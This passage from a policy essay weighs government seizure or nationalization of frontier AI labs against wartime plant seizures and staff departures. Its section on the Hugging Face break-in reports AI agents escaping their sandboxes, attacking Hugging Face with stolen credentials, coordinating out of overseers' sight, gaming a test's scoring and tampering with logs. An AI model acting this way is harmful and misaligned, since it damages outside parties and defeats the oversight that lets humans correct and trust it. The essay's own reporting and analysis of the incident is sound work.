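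Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal. She took sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned that month and criticized the company's oversight of military uses. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, but gave no total, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). DeepMind's British staff had meanwhile begun campaigning for a union, which Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described as potentially the first at a frontier lab.

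These cases show that some researchers will give up a prestigious job over a government contract. They give less support to the prediction that alignment researchers would leave first. Turner fits it, but Kalinowski built hardware, and Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on electrical grids. There is also no good evidence that the departures damaged the labs. DeepMind did struggle over the summer, and in August its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped down to become chairman. But Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the trouble to the causes named in the title. Dean left at the same time, but even Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), acknowledges that no public information ties Dean's exit to the Pentagon deal. In December 2026 OpenAI and Google were still among the three companies with the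 strongest public models.

Employees have had more success with their companies' politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also say they helped move the company toward accepting state regulation. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the attempt to settle with the Pentagon. But on October 1 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a sign that its tolerance of dissent had limits.

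In 2018, protests helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over. By 2026, however, the Pentagon had shown what it would do to a company that refused, and Google signed despite the protests. When the government applies pressure, a lab's executives may fear it more than they fear their own researchers.

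### How automation changes the bargain

Hallard concedes that the labs are trying to make their own employees less necessary. The essay's rough forecast is that AI will take over support, operations and finance jobs first and software engineering next. Whether it can replace the core researchers and alignment teams is an open question. As the staff shrinks, power moves toward a few executives, whom governments can replace, investigate or hold personally liable. Hallard argues that a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but that one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would resemble an ordinary defense contractor. The government might therefore get what it wants by waiting for the lab to automate its research.

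Much of that forecast has come true. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they could be close to fully automating AI research.

Automation weakens the slowdown in Hallard's scenario most of all. If AI agents do the programming, it matters less that human engineers have stopped working late. Automation also makes tacit knowledge less valuable, because more of a lab's expertise ends up in its models and in the records of what those models did. A government can seize both, which it can't do with an engineer's memory.

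Employees have still lost less power than the share of code written by AI suggests. Someone has to choose which research to pursue and decide whether to trust the results, and that work falls to the senior researchers with the most money and the best outside offers. Curi's account of their influence dates from October 2026, when AI was already doing most of the programming.

Staff losing power could be worse for safety than the collapse Hallard describes. A lab that fell behind would at least build less dangerous models than its rivals, but a heavily automated lab could stay at the frontier after its objectors left, with fewer people there to notice a problem or refuse an order.

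### Where employees could go

A lab that feared a takeover might try to leave the country first. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop it without asking Congress. To become independent, a company would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property. Export rules let the president block the chips, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze assets and stop transactions with foreigners if he declares an unusual threat from abroad. Secrecy would not help much, since smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand and a frontier lab would need to move millions.

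The administration has already used export controls against a lab, to restrict Fable 5 (Masnick, 2026). Redwood Research expects such controls to stop companies from leaving the country well before any nationalization, because blocking a move is legally much easier than taking ownership.

The company's threat to move abroad is therefore weak, but its employees can still quit. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, though it doubts they would remember enough to compete with American labs. Hallard's argument holds even if Redwood is right, because researchers who could not rebuild their lab abroad might still badly weaken it at home by leaving.

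Most of them would not need to go abroad anyway. If the government took over only one lab, its researchers could move to another across town, as Schwarzer did. If every lab accepted the same government terms, researchers who objected would have to give up frontier research to leave. Fewer would do that, so the threat to leave would be weaker. Foreign researchers are in a harder position, because many depend on visas. Hallard points out that the government could use visa renewals to steer them toward companies it favored, but that might also push some of them out of the country.

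### What the view predicts about seized firms

Hallard did not write about the Second World War, but the argument can be applied to companies seized during it. If coercion damages firms mainly through its effect on skilled staff, the engineers and managers with the best job prospects elsewhere should have left seized companies first. They should have been more likely to leave where the government changed the product or replaced the managers than where it only ended a strike. Effort should have fallen before people quit, so output per worker should have dropped even in plants that kept their machines and most of their workforce.

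Seizures should also have done less damage to a coal mine or textile mill, which could run on established routines, than to an aircraft maker or drug company, which needed people who could solve new problems. Thierer's argument likewise implies that seized firms would go on making existing products but develop fewer new ones. Longer seizures should have done more harm, and customers who left during a seizure should have been slow to return.

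These predictions are harder to test against wartime seizures for two reasons. First, some firms, such as Brewster, were already in trouble before the government seized them, so poor results afterward are weak evidence that seizure did harm, though an improvement would be strong evidence against the view. Second, wartime rules made it difficult for workers in essential industries to change jobs, and men of military age risked losing their draft deferments if they quit. Engineers who stayed at a seized aircraft plant in 1943 may therefore have had nowhere better to go. An AI lab would have more reason to worry about losing staff if engineers left despite those obstacles.

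## The view that public operation would serve safety better

Hallard and Thierer assume that a private lab has something worth protecting, but other writers think private ownership is the problem. They argue that investors want a return and rivals keep releasing better models, so a lab that spends extra months on safety work loses money and customers. A public operator would have neither investors nor commercial rivals, so it could take the extra time. People who hold this view agree on little else. Some are on the left and distrust the Pentagon, while one of the most influential wanted the national security agencies in charge.

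### Turning the labs into public agencies

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, set out the fullest proposal in an August 2026 *Guardian* essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They write that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google would do with AI and promised to develop it for everyone's benefit. They argue that market incentives then turned both labs into ordinary corporations that protect their investors.

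The proposal would split each lab in two. The research and product teams would become a public institution like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on how much it could charge to pay for new infrastructure. The public lab would decide how much computing power to spend on training by weighing the costs and benefits to the public, so rival companies would no longer run duplicate training projects to impress investors. The public lab would also stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

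Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal, researchers would get civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with that could leave. They are describing what should happen after the AI market has crashed, when few private labs could offer researchers more, so the exodus Hallard predicts would be less likely. The government would not have this advantage if it seized a healthy lab while rivals were still hiring.

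The crash had not come by the time they wrote. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, though it called that profitability fragile. That month, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders had also made the milder proposal that governments build their own models to compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. They said explicitly that they did not want to seize corporate AI. They therefore support nationalization as a way to rescue failed companies, but not as a way to take over a successful one in an emergency.

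In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published by the news site Zeteo in October 2026, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the public cannot see inside the labs and has no reason to trust the people who run them. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He also cites a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do a billion dollars' worth of damage. Ackerman writes that the labs are either building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to attract investors, and he thinks both are reasons to take AI away from them.

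When he reposted the essay as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he added that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A writer at Reason (2026) made that objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the big AI companies, and it is a stronger objection to taking all of it.

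In a November 2025 essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman acknowledges that the law is against him, citing the steel ruling and the lapse of the requisition power, which he wants Congress to restore. His plan is to wait until the companies need a bailout, then impose contract terms just short of confiscation or put them into receivership. The owners could sue, but the military would already have operational control of their data centers. Ackerman wants to convert the defense industry to civilian purposes, yet his method starts by handing the labs to the Pentagon. He explains how to take control in much more detail than who would test the models afterward.

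Some of Ackerman's natural allies doubt that a change of owner would make much difference. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a public bailout should mean public ownership, but the magazine also published a reply, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*. The reply treats AI as a tool designed to cheapen labor, which it would remain under any owner. A similar doubt applies to safety, since a government that took over a lab to get more powerful models sooner would hardly change the lab's aims.

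### Aschenbrenner's argument from security

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the national security case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on June 4, 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he had been an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring.

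His argument starts with the risk of theft. A finished model is a file, and anyone who steals it can run the model without its developer's precautions. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he describes security as a tragedy of the commons. If protective measures slow research by 10 percent, the only lab to adopt them falls behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab did. Strong enough protection against Chinese intelligence would also require measures that he thinks only a government can provide, such as intensive vetting and the threat of prison for leaking secrets. Researchers would work in secure facilities under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.

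*IV. The Project* extends the argument to alignment. A lab might see ambiguous warning signs and want to delay its next training run by three months, but its American rivals might not wait, and China might be close behind. A single national project could decide to "spend some of our lead" on safety, whereas competing companies would first have to agree to slow down together. The essay also argues that regulation would be too slow for a crisis that, like a war, changed every week, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

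Aschenbrenner imagined the labs merging more or less voluntarily and working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not expect the government to own them. He was not confident that the government would manage the project well, but he thought the alternative was worse.

He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In early 2026 Altman said it had long seemed to him that a government project might be a better way to build AGI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism quotes him as saying he didn't think nationalization was "super likely on the current trajectory". As of early December 2026, the labs have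 not merged, and the government has relied on contracts, early access and occasional restrictions.

Private labs are trying to solve the security problem themselves. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a leader of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people says the group aims to make the highest level of protection available to American labs within three years. If it succeeds, Aschenbrenner will lose his best reason for thinking that only a government can secure the labs, though the argument about racing would not be affected.

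### The Superalignment team

Supporters of public operation can point to what happened to Aschenbrenner's old team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share.

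This is good evidence that a company can make a public commitment to alignment work and then fail to provide the resources for it. Computing power that goes to a long-term research team can't go to products, and no customer would notice if the team got less. But there were other causes. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so his position at the company was already difficult.

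Leike's next move also complicates the case for a public monopoly. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, where he built a team to work on the same problems. Competition may have left the OpenAI team short of resources, but it also meant he could move to another well-funded lab. If a single national project had cut his budget, he would have had no comparable place to go.

### The Hugging Face break-in

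The most recent evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, and each was supposed to be confined to its own sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

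OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate. They spent six days at the company, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary for Redwood Research that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the test's answers, but METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the test was scored. At least one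 agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to an extract that a reader quoted under the copy of the report on LessWrong, an online forum.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had found. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

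OpenAI's point about the other labs has some support. Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Supporters of public operation can take this as evidence that the whole industry is moving too fast. It could equally mean that nobody knows how to stop capable agents from cheating, in which case a public lab running the same test would have had the same trouble. Investigators would need to know whether OpenAI had skipped precautions to save time or money to tell which explanation is right. California's claim about ignored warnings is relevant to that question, but METR's investigators mainly studied what the agents did.

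The aftermath is an argument for keeping the labs private. California could sue OpenAI because it is a company. Sovereign immunity would protect a federal agency from most such claims, and states generally cannot regulate federal operations. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, would have had much less leverage over the Pentagon. An outside investigation might also have been harder to arrange at a classified project, although METR's access was limited too. The reader on LessWrong complained about OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents, like those that follow plane crashes.

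Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to provide the oversight. That may work for a civilian laboratory with public models, but secrecy would make it much harder. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project, which would give legislators some say over who ran it but little knowledge of what happened inside.

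### Whether a public operator would be free of pressure

A public lab would have no shareholders, but government officials would still demand results. Hegseth has called for more risk-taking in government and industry to make the military an "AI-first" force (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), and the Anthropic dispute began because his department wanted fewer restrictions on a model. If that department ran a lab, the lab's alignment researchers would probably face at least as much pressure as they do now, and the officials applying it could classify their objections.

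Aschenbrenner writes that the head of the government project he envisions would have to build AGI "and to build it fast". He hopes that merging the labs and stopping theft would give the country a long enough lead to slow down when necessary. He estimates that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source models only a few months behind the leading labs. If they are right, a merger would end the race between American companies but leave the merged project little time to spare. Better security might lengthen the lead, but only gradually.

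*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that his framing is itself dangerous. It draws on research into why great powers fail to deal with threats to human survival, and warns that once governments treat a technology as a matter of national security, they tend to put winning ahead of reducing the shared danger. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that the security measures needed to protect against hostile states would also slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner accepts some slowdown and says it would be less painful if the labs started early and tightened security gradually.

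A civilian agency would be under less military pressure, but civilian agencies have deadlines too. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often, and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. If the government seized a lab and ran it through its existing managers, a public agency would likewise set the schedule, and the managers would be anxious to please it.

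Schneier and Sanders oppose the government taking shares in AI companies because it would then want those companies to grow. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. A public agency that held no shares would avoid that incentive but would still be exposed to politics. Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute warns of favoritism and cronyism under central control, and several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would not run AI for the public good. One of them thought the proposal might still be useful to other countries or to a later American government. Aschenbrenner argued that the government would be needed "regardless of the Administration", because he trusted courts, laws and military traditions more than he trusted any company's board.

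These proposals also conflict. Schneier and Sanders want models open to public inspection, whereas Aschenbrenner wants them kept from nearly everyone. Outsiders could find faults in an open model, but a hostile state could copy it. A restricted model would be harder to steal, but its faults would be visible mainly to people whose careers depended on the project.

Public ownership does not settle any of this, so some writers have tried to design the safeguards separately. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes mandatory reports whenever a project reaches certain levels of computing power or finds a worrying capability, formal channels for dissent, and stronger whistleblower protection. It would also let technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause. A government could build these rules into a new institution, or require private labs to adopt them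 without taking the labs over.

### National laboratories and emergency seizures

National laboratories took years to set up. The first grew out of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had mostly chosen to join. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the project's sites the following year and built a system of laboratories around them. The government usually owns the site and hires a university or company to run it. Contractors now operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most of the scientists there work outside the civil service and its pay scales.

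That arrangement looks a little like a wartime seizure in which the company stayed on as the government's operating agent. But a laboratory contractor has negotiated its contract and wants to renew it, and the staff applied for their jobs. The operator of a seized plant had often just lost a fight with the government and was waiting to get the business back. Managers and researchers at a frontier lab seized by presidential order would be in the same position. Los Alamos and Argonne show that the government can sponsor excellent research over decades, but they are poor evidence of how the first six months of a seizure would go.

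Aschenbrenner would largely agree. He wanted Washington to act a couple of years before a crisis to give it time to prepare officials and build a functioning merged lab, and he predicted much more chaos if it stepped in at the last moment. Supporters of public operation are therefore defending a version that Congress plans in advance, whereas the wartime seizures are evidence about something closer to the last-minute intervention he feared.

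### What the view predicts about seized firms

If private owners and managers cause the trouble, companies the government seized for bad management, such as Brewster, should have recovered once it replaced the people in charge. Companies that kept their managers should have changed much less. Quality should have improved along with output, since an operator with no profits to protect would have less reason to ship defective goods.

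If this view is right, safety should have improved most where private owners had been saving money on it. Coal mining is a good test because it killed many workers and the Interior Department took over the mines more than once. Federal operators should have enforced stricter rules than the owners had, and closed dangerous mines even when the country needed coal. Some of the improvement should have disappeared when the owners regained control, unless a new law or union contract preserved it.

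Skeptics predict that the urgency of war would replace profit as the pressure against safety. If they are right, officials kept seized mines open despite known hazards and judged plants by their deliveries. The government seized these businesses when it badly needed their products, so the record is a demanding test of public operation. If safety improved even then, supporters could reasonably expect at least as much from a public lab in peacetime. If safety did not improve, supporters could still blame the war, but a president who seized a frontier lab would probably be acting in a similar emergency.

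## Who ran seized firms, and which practices changed

The standard wartime order discouraged officials from taking real charge of a seized company. Supporters and critics of a frontier lab takeover both expect officials to take charge, but they disagree about whether it would be good for the government to change how the lab works.

### The standard order

In a typical order on November 3, 1944, President Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to take over the plants of eight companies in or near Toledo, Ohio, including the carmaker Willys-Overland (*Executive Order 9496*). A labor dispute had stopped work at some of the plants and threatened to stop it at the others.

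The first of the order's five clauses gave the Secretary almost unlimited authority. He could take any plant, or part of one, where the dispute had interrupted or threatened production, and any other property used to run it. He could operate the plants however he thought the war required, exercise the companies' contract rights, and keep or hire anyone he liked.

The next two clauses narrowed that authority. Clause 2 required the Secretary to keep the terms of employment in effect when he took possession, unless someone changed them through a procedure in the War Labor Disputes Act. Clause 3 required him to let managers go on managing "to the maximum degree possible, consistent with the aims of this order". Clause 4 let him protect the plants, the workers, anyone looking for work there, and their families and homes, and also required other federal agencies, including the draft authorities,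 to help him. Clause 5 repeated the act's sixty-day limit and left him to decide when the sixty days began.

Two months before the Toledo order, Roosevelt (1944) had used nearly the same clauses in *Executive Order 9473*, which covered the International Nickel Company's plants in West Virginia.

These clauses protected working terms much more firmly than anything else in the plant. An officer could not change wages on his own authority, but he could remove a manager if the Secretary decided that the aims of the order required it. No clause protected production methods, inspection or research. That hardly mattered in a machine shop, because the government wanted the same parts made in the same way. At a frontier lab, an order copied from Toledo would protect researchers' salaries but not the decisions that matter most for safety, which are production decisions such as how long to test a model,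 whether to release it and what to train it to refuse.

### Who could change working terms

Under the procedure mentioned in clause 2, the 1943 act let either the agency running the plant or a majority of the plant's employees apply to the National War Labor Board for a change. The board could then order any change it considered fair and reasonable that did not conflict with federal law. If the president approved, the agency had to comply. The act did not give the owner a right to apply.

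The Army also seldom applied to the board for changes. According to Fairchild and Grossman, it was reluctant to do so unless the company and the union both wanted the change, or production required it and serious controversy was unlikely. When a union applied, the Army told the board the relevant facts and gave no opinion.

When the Army seized a firm because its owner had defied a board order on working terms, however, it had to put that order into effect. The board wrote its orders in general language because it expected the employer and the union to agree on the details. When one side refused, Army officers had to decide what the order meant for particular jobs. Sometimes conditions had changed since the board ruled, and the officers had to ask for new instructions. An instruction to rid a model of unnecessary refusals would be at least as vague, and officials would depend on the lab's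 own researchers to interpret it.

The 1943 act has expired, so a lab's employees would have this protection only if Congress or the president provided it again. Even then, the protection would depend largely on what the lab had put in writing. A researcher could argue that a contractual right to take safety concerns to an outside evaluator was a term of employment, but she would have a much weaker case if her bosses had merely been in the habit of listening to her.

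### Three ways to run a plant

In most seizures the company stayed on as operating agent. According to Fairchild and Grossman, the main difficulty with this arrangement was that nobody had clearly divided responsibilities between the Army and the company. The Army gradually settled on a few rules for handling workers' grievances. If the labor contract required arbitration, the Army stayed out. If arbitration was optional, the Army made the company accept it once talks had failed. If the contract did not mention arbitration, an officer took part in the final stage of the grievance process and normally followed the advice of an impartial outsider.

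Managers and union officials both tried to use the Army. Managers saw a chance to punish strike leaders, tighten discipline and abolish union limits on production. Union officials hoped to get rid of hostile supervisors and obtain wage information the company had withheld. In some plants, the Army required managers to get its approval for serious disciplinary action until tempers cooled. A seized lab would have factions too. Product managers who thought the safety team was too slow could complain to the official in charge, and the safety team could ask the same official for powers the lab's executives had refused it.

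Sometimes a takeover of this kind did almost nothing to settle the original dispute. After a strike stopped work at Cleveland Graphite Bronze, the Army put a lieutenant colonel in charge of the company in September 1944 and left after about two months. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*, federal conciliators eventually decided the case behind the strike in the company's favor.

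The government could also put its own people in charge, as it did with the Toledo, Peoria & Western, a Midwestern railroad. Its president, George McNear, had refused arbitration and answered a personal appeal from Roosevelt with a bitter telegram. Time's *Featherbedridden McNear* reports that the government removed him in March 1942 and made John Barriger, a transport official, federal manager. Congress had not yet frozen employment terms, and Roosevelt's order let the Office of Defense Transportation set whatever terms it thought proper.

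A year later McNear used federal records to compare the government's results with his own. He found that the government employed 48.8 percent more people but ran only 3.3 percent more train-miles, Time reported. McNear wanted his railroad back, and train-miles do not measure how much freight the trains carried. But the difference in staffing is so large that Barriger had probably changed how the railroad operated. Federal management did not settle the conflict between McNear and his union employees, who struck as soon as he got the railroad back in October 1945, after 42 months, according to Time's *Afternoon in Gridley*.

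The least common method was to bring in another company. Fairchild and Grossman write that the Army did this only once, at S. A. Woods. Winkler's *The construction of USS Atlanta and the Navy seizure of Federal Shipbuilding* describes a similar Navy case from 1943. The Navy seized the Los Angeles Shipbuilding and Drydock Corporation because of gross mismanagement, made an inventory and handed the yard to Todd Shipbuilding, which operated it until 1989. A president who thought a lab's leaders were reckless might prefer this method because it would remove them, perhaps permanently.

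### S. A. Woods

The S. A. Woods Machine Company in South Boston made woodworking machinery, electric motors and, more recently, artillery shells. About a thousand of its employees belonged to a union, according to an episode of the podcast HUB History that quotes Ohly's *Industrialists in Olive Drab*. In the spring of 1942 the union asked for maintenance of membership, arbitration of disputes under the contract and a way to adjust production rates when materials or methods changed. The company's president, Harry Dodge, agreed to a pay raise but refused the other demands.

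On August 1, the War Labor Board ordered Dodge to accept them. He invited the board to sue him so that a court could decide whether it had the power to give the order. The board declined, insisting that its decision was final. The union stayed at work because the board had promised to enforce the order, so the shell plant was in full production when the Army seized it.

Major Ralph Gow, a former production manager at another Massachusetts company, arrived on the evening of August 19 with about 200 military police. They posted armed guards in every department, and the night shift kept working. The next morning the guards turned away about 25 workers because the numbers on their cards and badges did not match. Company officials corrected the errors, and the guards let the workers in.

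Dodge had offered to cooperate if the Army took only the shell plant. Gow took only that plant at first, but the War Department soon told him to take the woodworking and motor plants as well. Dodge called this punitive, because nobody at those two plants was involved in the dispute. Gow dismissed Dodge and the company's general manager two days after arriving.

Gow then had to run the business. He negotiated with insurers over the workers' accident coverage, put his own name on the invoices, and argued with the company about its records, its mail and its sales offices around the country. Army lawyers weren't sure whether the government could apply a union-membership rule to people on the federal payroll, or give them the back pay the company had promised. The War Department could not persuade the directors to replace the managers, as it had at Air Associates, because Dodge and his vice president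 held a controlling interest.

In late September the War Department decided to find another operator. It chose the Murray Company of Dallas, which made cotton-processing machinery, after checking its labor record and getting the national union's approval. The government took a lease on the South Boston property through condemnation proceedings, rented the plant to Murray and gave the company shell contracts like the old ones. Murray signed a contract with the union that included everything the board had ordered. The troops left in mid-October.

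Within about two months, the workers were therefore under the disputed terms while still making shells in the same plant. Murray could step in because shells were a standard product and the workforce already knew how to make them. Probably only another frontier lab could run a seized one, and it would see a competitor's models and training methods. The War Department also chose Murray partly for its attitude toward the disputed issue. A government that had seized a lab because its model refused military requests would likewise look for an operator willing to remove the refusals.

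The Army soon lost interest in the shells, because it could buy all it needed elsewhere for less. But by then the country was short of woodworking machinery, and much of the lumber industry relied on the South Boston plant for spare parts. Murray did not want to make the machinery unless it also got the more profitable shell contracts. Returning the plants to Dodge would probably have provoked a strike, because he would have resisted the union's terms. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson therefore had the Army keep ordering shells. The Army returned the property at the end of August 1945, and Dodge later won $889,743.73 in a lawsuit over his costs.

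The government thus stayed for three years, mostly to protect a ruling about union membership and a product that had not interested it when it seized the company. Officials who took over an AI lab to settle a dispute about one model might likewise stay because other agencies had come to depend on a different one.

### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was much larger than S. A. Woods and resisted even harder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945) that the company sold about $600 million of goods a year through 640 department stores, 190 catalogue offices and nine mail-order houses, all managed from Chicago. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1942 he accepted a union contract in Chicago only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. He refused to renew it when it ran out, and his workers struck in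 April 1944.

Roosevelt put the Commerce Department in charge of the first seizure of Montgomery Ward. On April 27 Avery refused to leave his office, and Attorney General Francis Biddle had two soldiers carry him out. Newspapers across the country printed the photograph, and about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that Avery kept managing most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government held a union election and left less than two weeks after it arrived. The union won the election, but Avery still would not extend the contract.

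The Army took over at the end of December, this time in several cities from New York to Oregon, and it was more thorough. It seized the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. It also took several sites that had no labor dispute, because the sites with disputes could not operate without them. Army officers had to check constantly that the remaining supervisors were obeying the new rules.

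Even so, the union waited months for the terms the War Labor Board had ordered. The Justice Department had asked a court to confirm that the seizure was legal, and the Army did very little about the union's main demands for fear of harming the case. In January 1945 the judge ruled that the seizure was unlawful because the 1943 act covered production but not retail sales. He let the Army stay during an appeal. An appeals court reversed him in June, but uncertainty about the company's revenues then caused more delay. Fairchild and Grossman write that the workers had become embittered. By the time the government left in October, it had put most of the union's demands into effect.

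The Army made smaller changes more easily. The company had banned union activity on its premises and barred the unions from using bulletin boards. The Army got a ruling on this from the National Labor Relations Board and promptly applied it. The unions also wanted to know what individual workers earned. The National Labor Relations Board told the Army that the law did not require the company to disclose this, but the Justice Department and the War Labor Board did not object, and the Army gave the unions the figures. One union asked to change all the basic terms of employment in certain stores, but the seizure ended before anyone had to decide on the request.

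A lab's managers would have more ways to resist than Avery had. The Army could easily tell whether a store manager had put up a bulletin board, but an official would find it much harder to tell whether a research manager had tried to retrain a model or had quietly let the project fail.

### Railroads and steel mills in the Korean War

The government interfered with managers even less during the Korean War. Truman seized the railroads in August 1950, and the Army held them until May 1952, but the companies' own officers kept running the trains.

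According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the steel companies' presidents stayed on in 1952 as "operating managers for the United States" and were ordered to follow Commerce Secretary Sawyer's regulations and directions. Unless he decided otherwise, the managements would carry on as before, collecting and spending money in their companies' names and even paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer while their presidents were working for him. If the government seized a lab in this way, officials would learn what its models could do mainly from executives who were trying to end the seizure.

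The wartime formula froze the terms of employment, but Truman let Sawyer set them. Since the dispute was about the terms of new labor contracts, this gave Sawyer power over the disputed issue and left nearly everything else to the companies. Sawyer never got to use that power. When the Supreme Court took the case on May 3, it barred him from changing the terms unless both sides agreed, and its ruling in June ended the seizure.

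### The Navy at Federal Shipbuilding

When a company had defied a ruling, the government usually overrode the disputed practice and left most of the firm's other practices alone. The Navy did almost the opposite at the Federal Shipbuilding yard in Kearny, New Jersey, in 1941.

U.S. Steel owned the yard, which was building cruisers and destroyers. About 16,000 workers were idle after the union struck that August. The two sides had agreed on wages and hours, and only union security remained unsettled, according to Time's *Navy Moves In*. The National Defense Mediation Board, the War Labor Board's predecessor, had recommended maintenance of membership. The company refused and offered the yard to the Navy instead. In *Executive Order 8868*, Roosevelt (1941) blamed the stoppage on that refusal but did not tell the Navy to carry out the recommendation.

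The workers went back cheerfully, expecting the Navy to give them what the company had refused. But on the day of the seizure, senior Navy officials had agreed to keep the existing terms and make no commitment on the membership rule. The Mediation Board later told Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, the officer in charge, to dismiss workers who had let their union membership lapse. Bowen passed the instruction to Navy Secretary Frank Knox, who put it in his desk and ignored it. Winkler describes Knox as a pro-business Republican who did not want to enforce the rule. The union got its membership agreement in May 1942, more than four months after the Navy had given the yard back.

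Bowen replaced the yard's president, Lynn Korndorff, and his inner circle, but kept most of the other managers. Time reported that the old officers stayed nearby and gave what the Navy called "damned good advice". Under Korndorff, foremen had bullied men into working in unsafe conditions, and several workers had died. Neither the strike nor Roosevelt's order had been about safety, but Bowen was appalled by the death rate. He introduced safety training for new employees, hired outside consultants to study the hazards, and walked around the yard so often that he could deal with many problems early.

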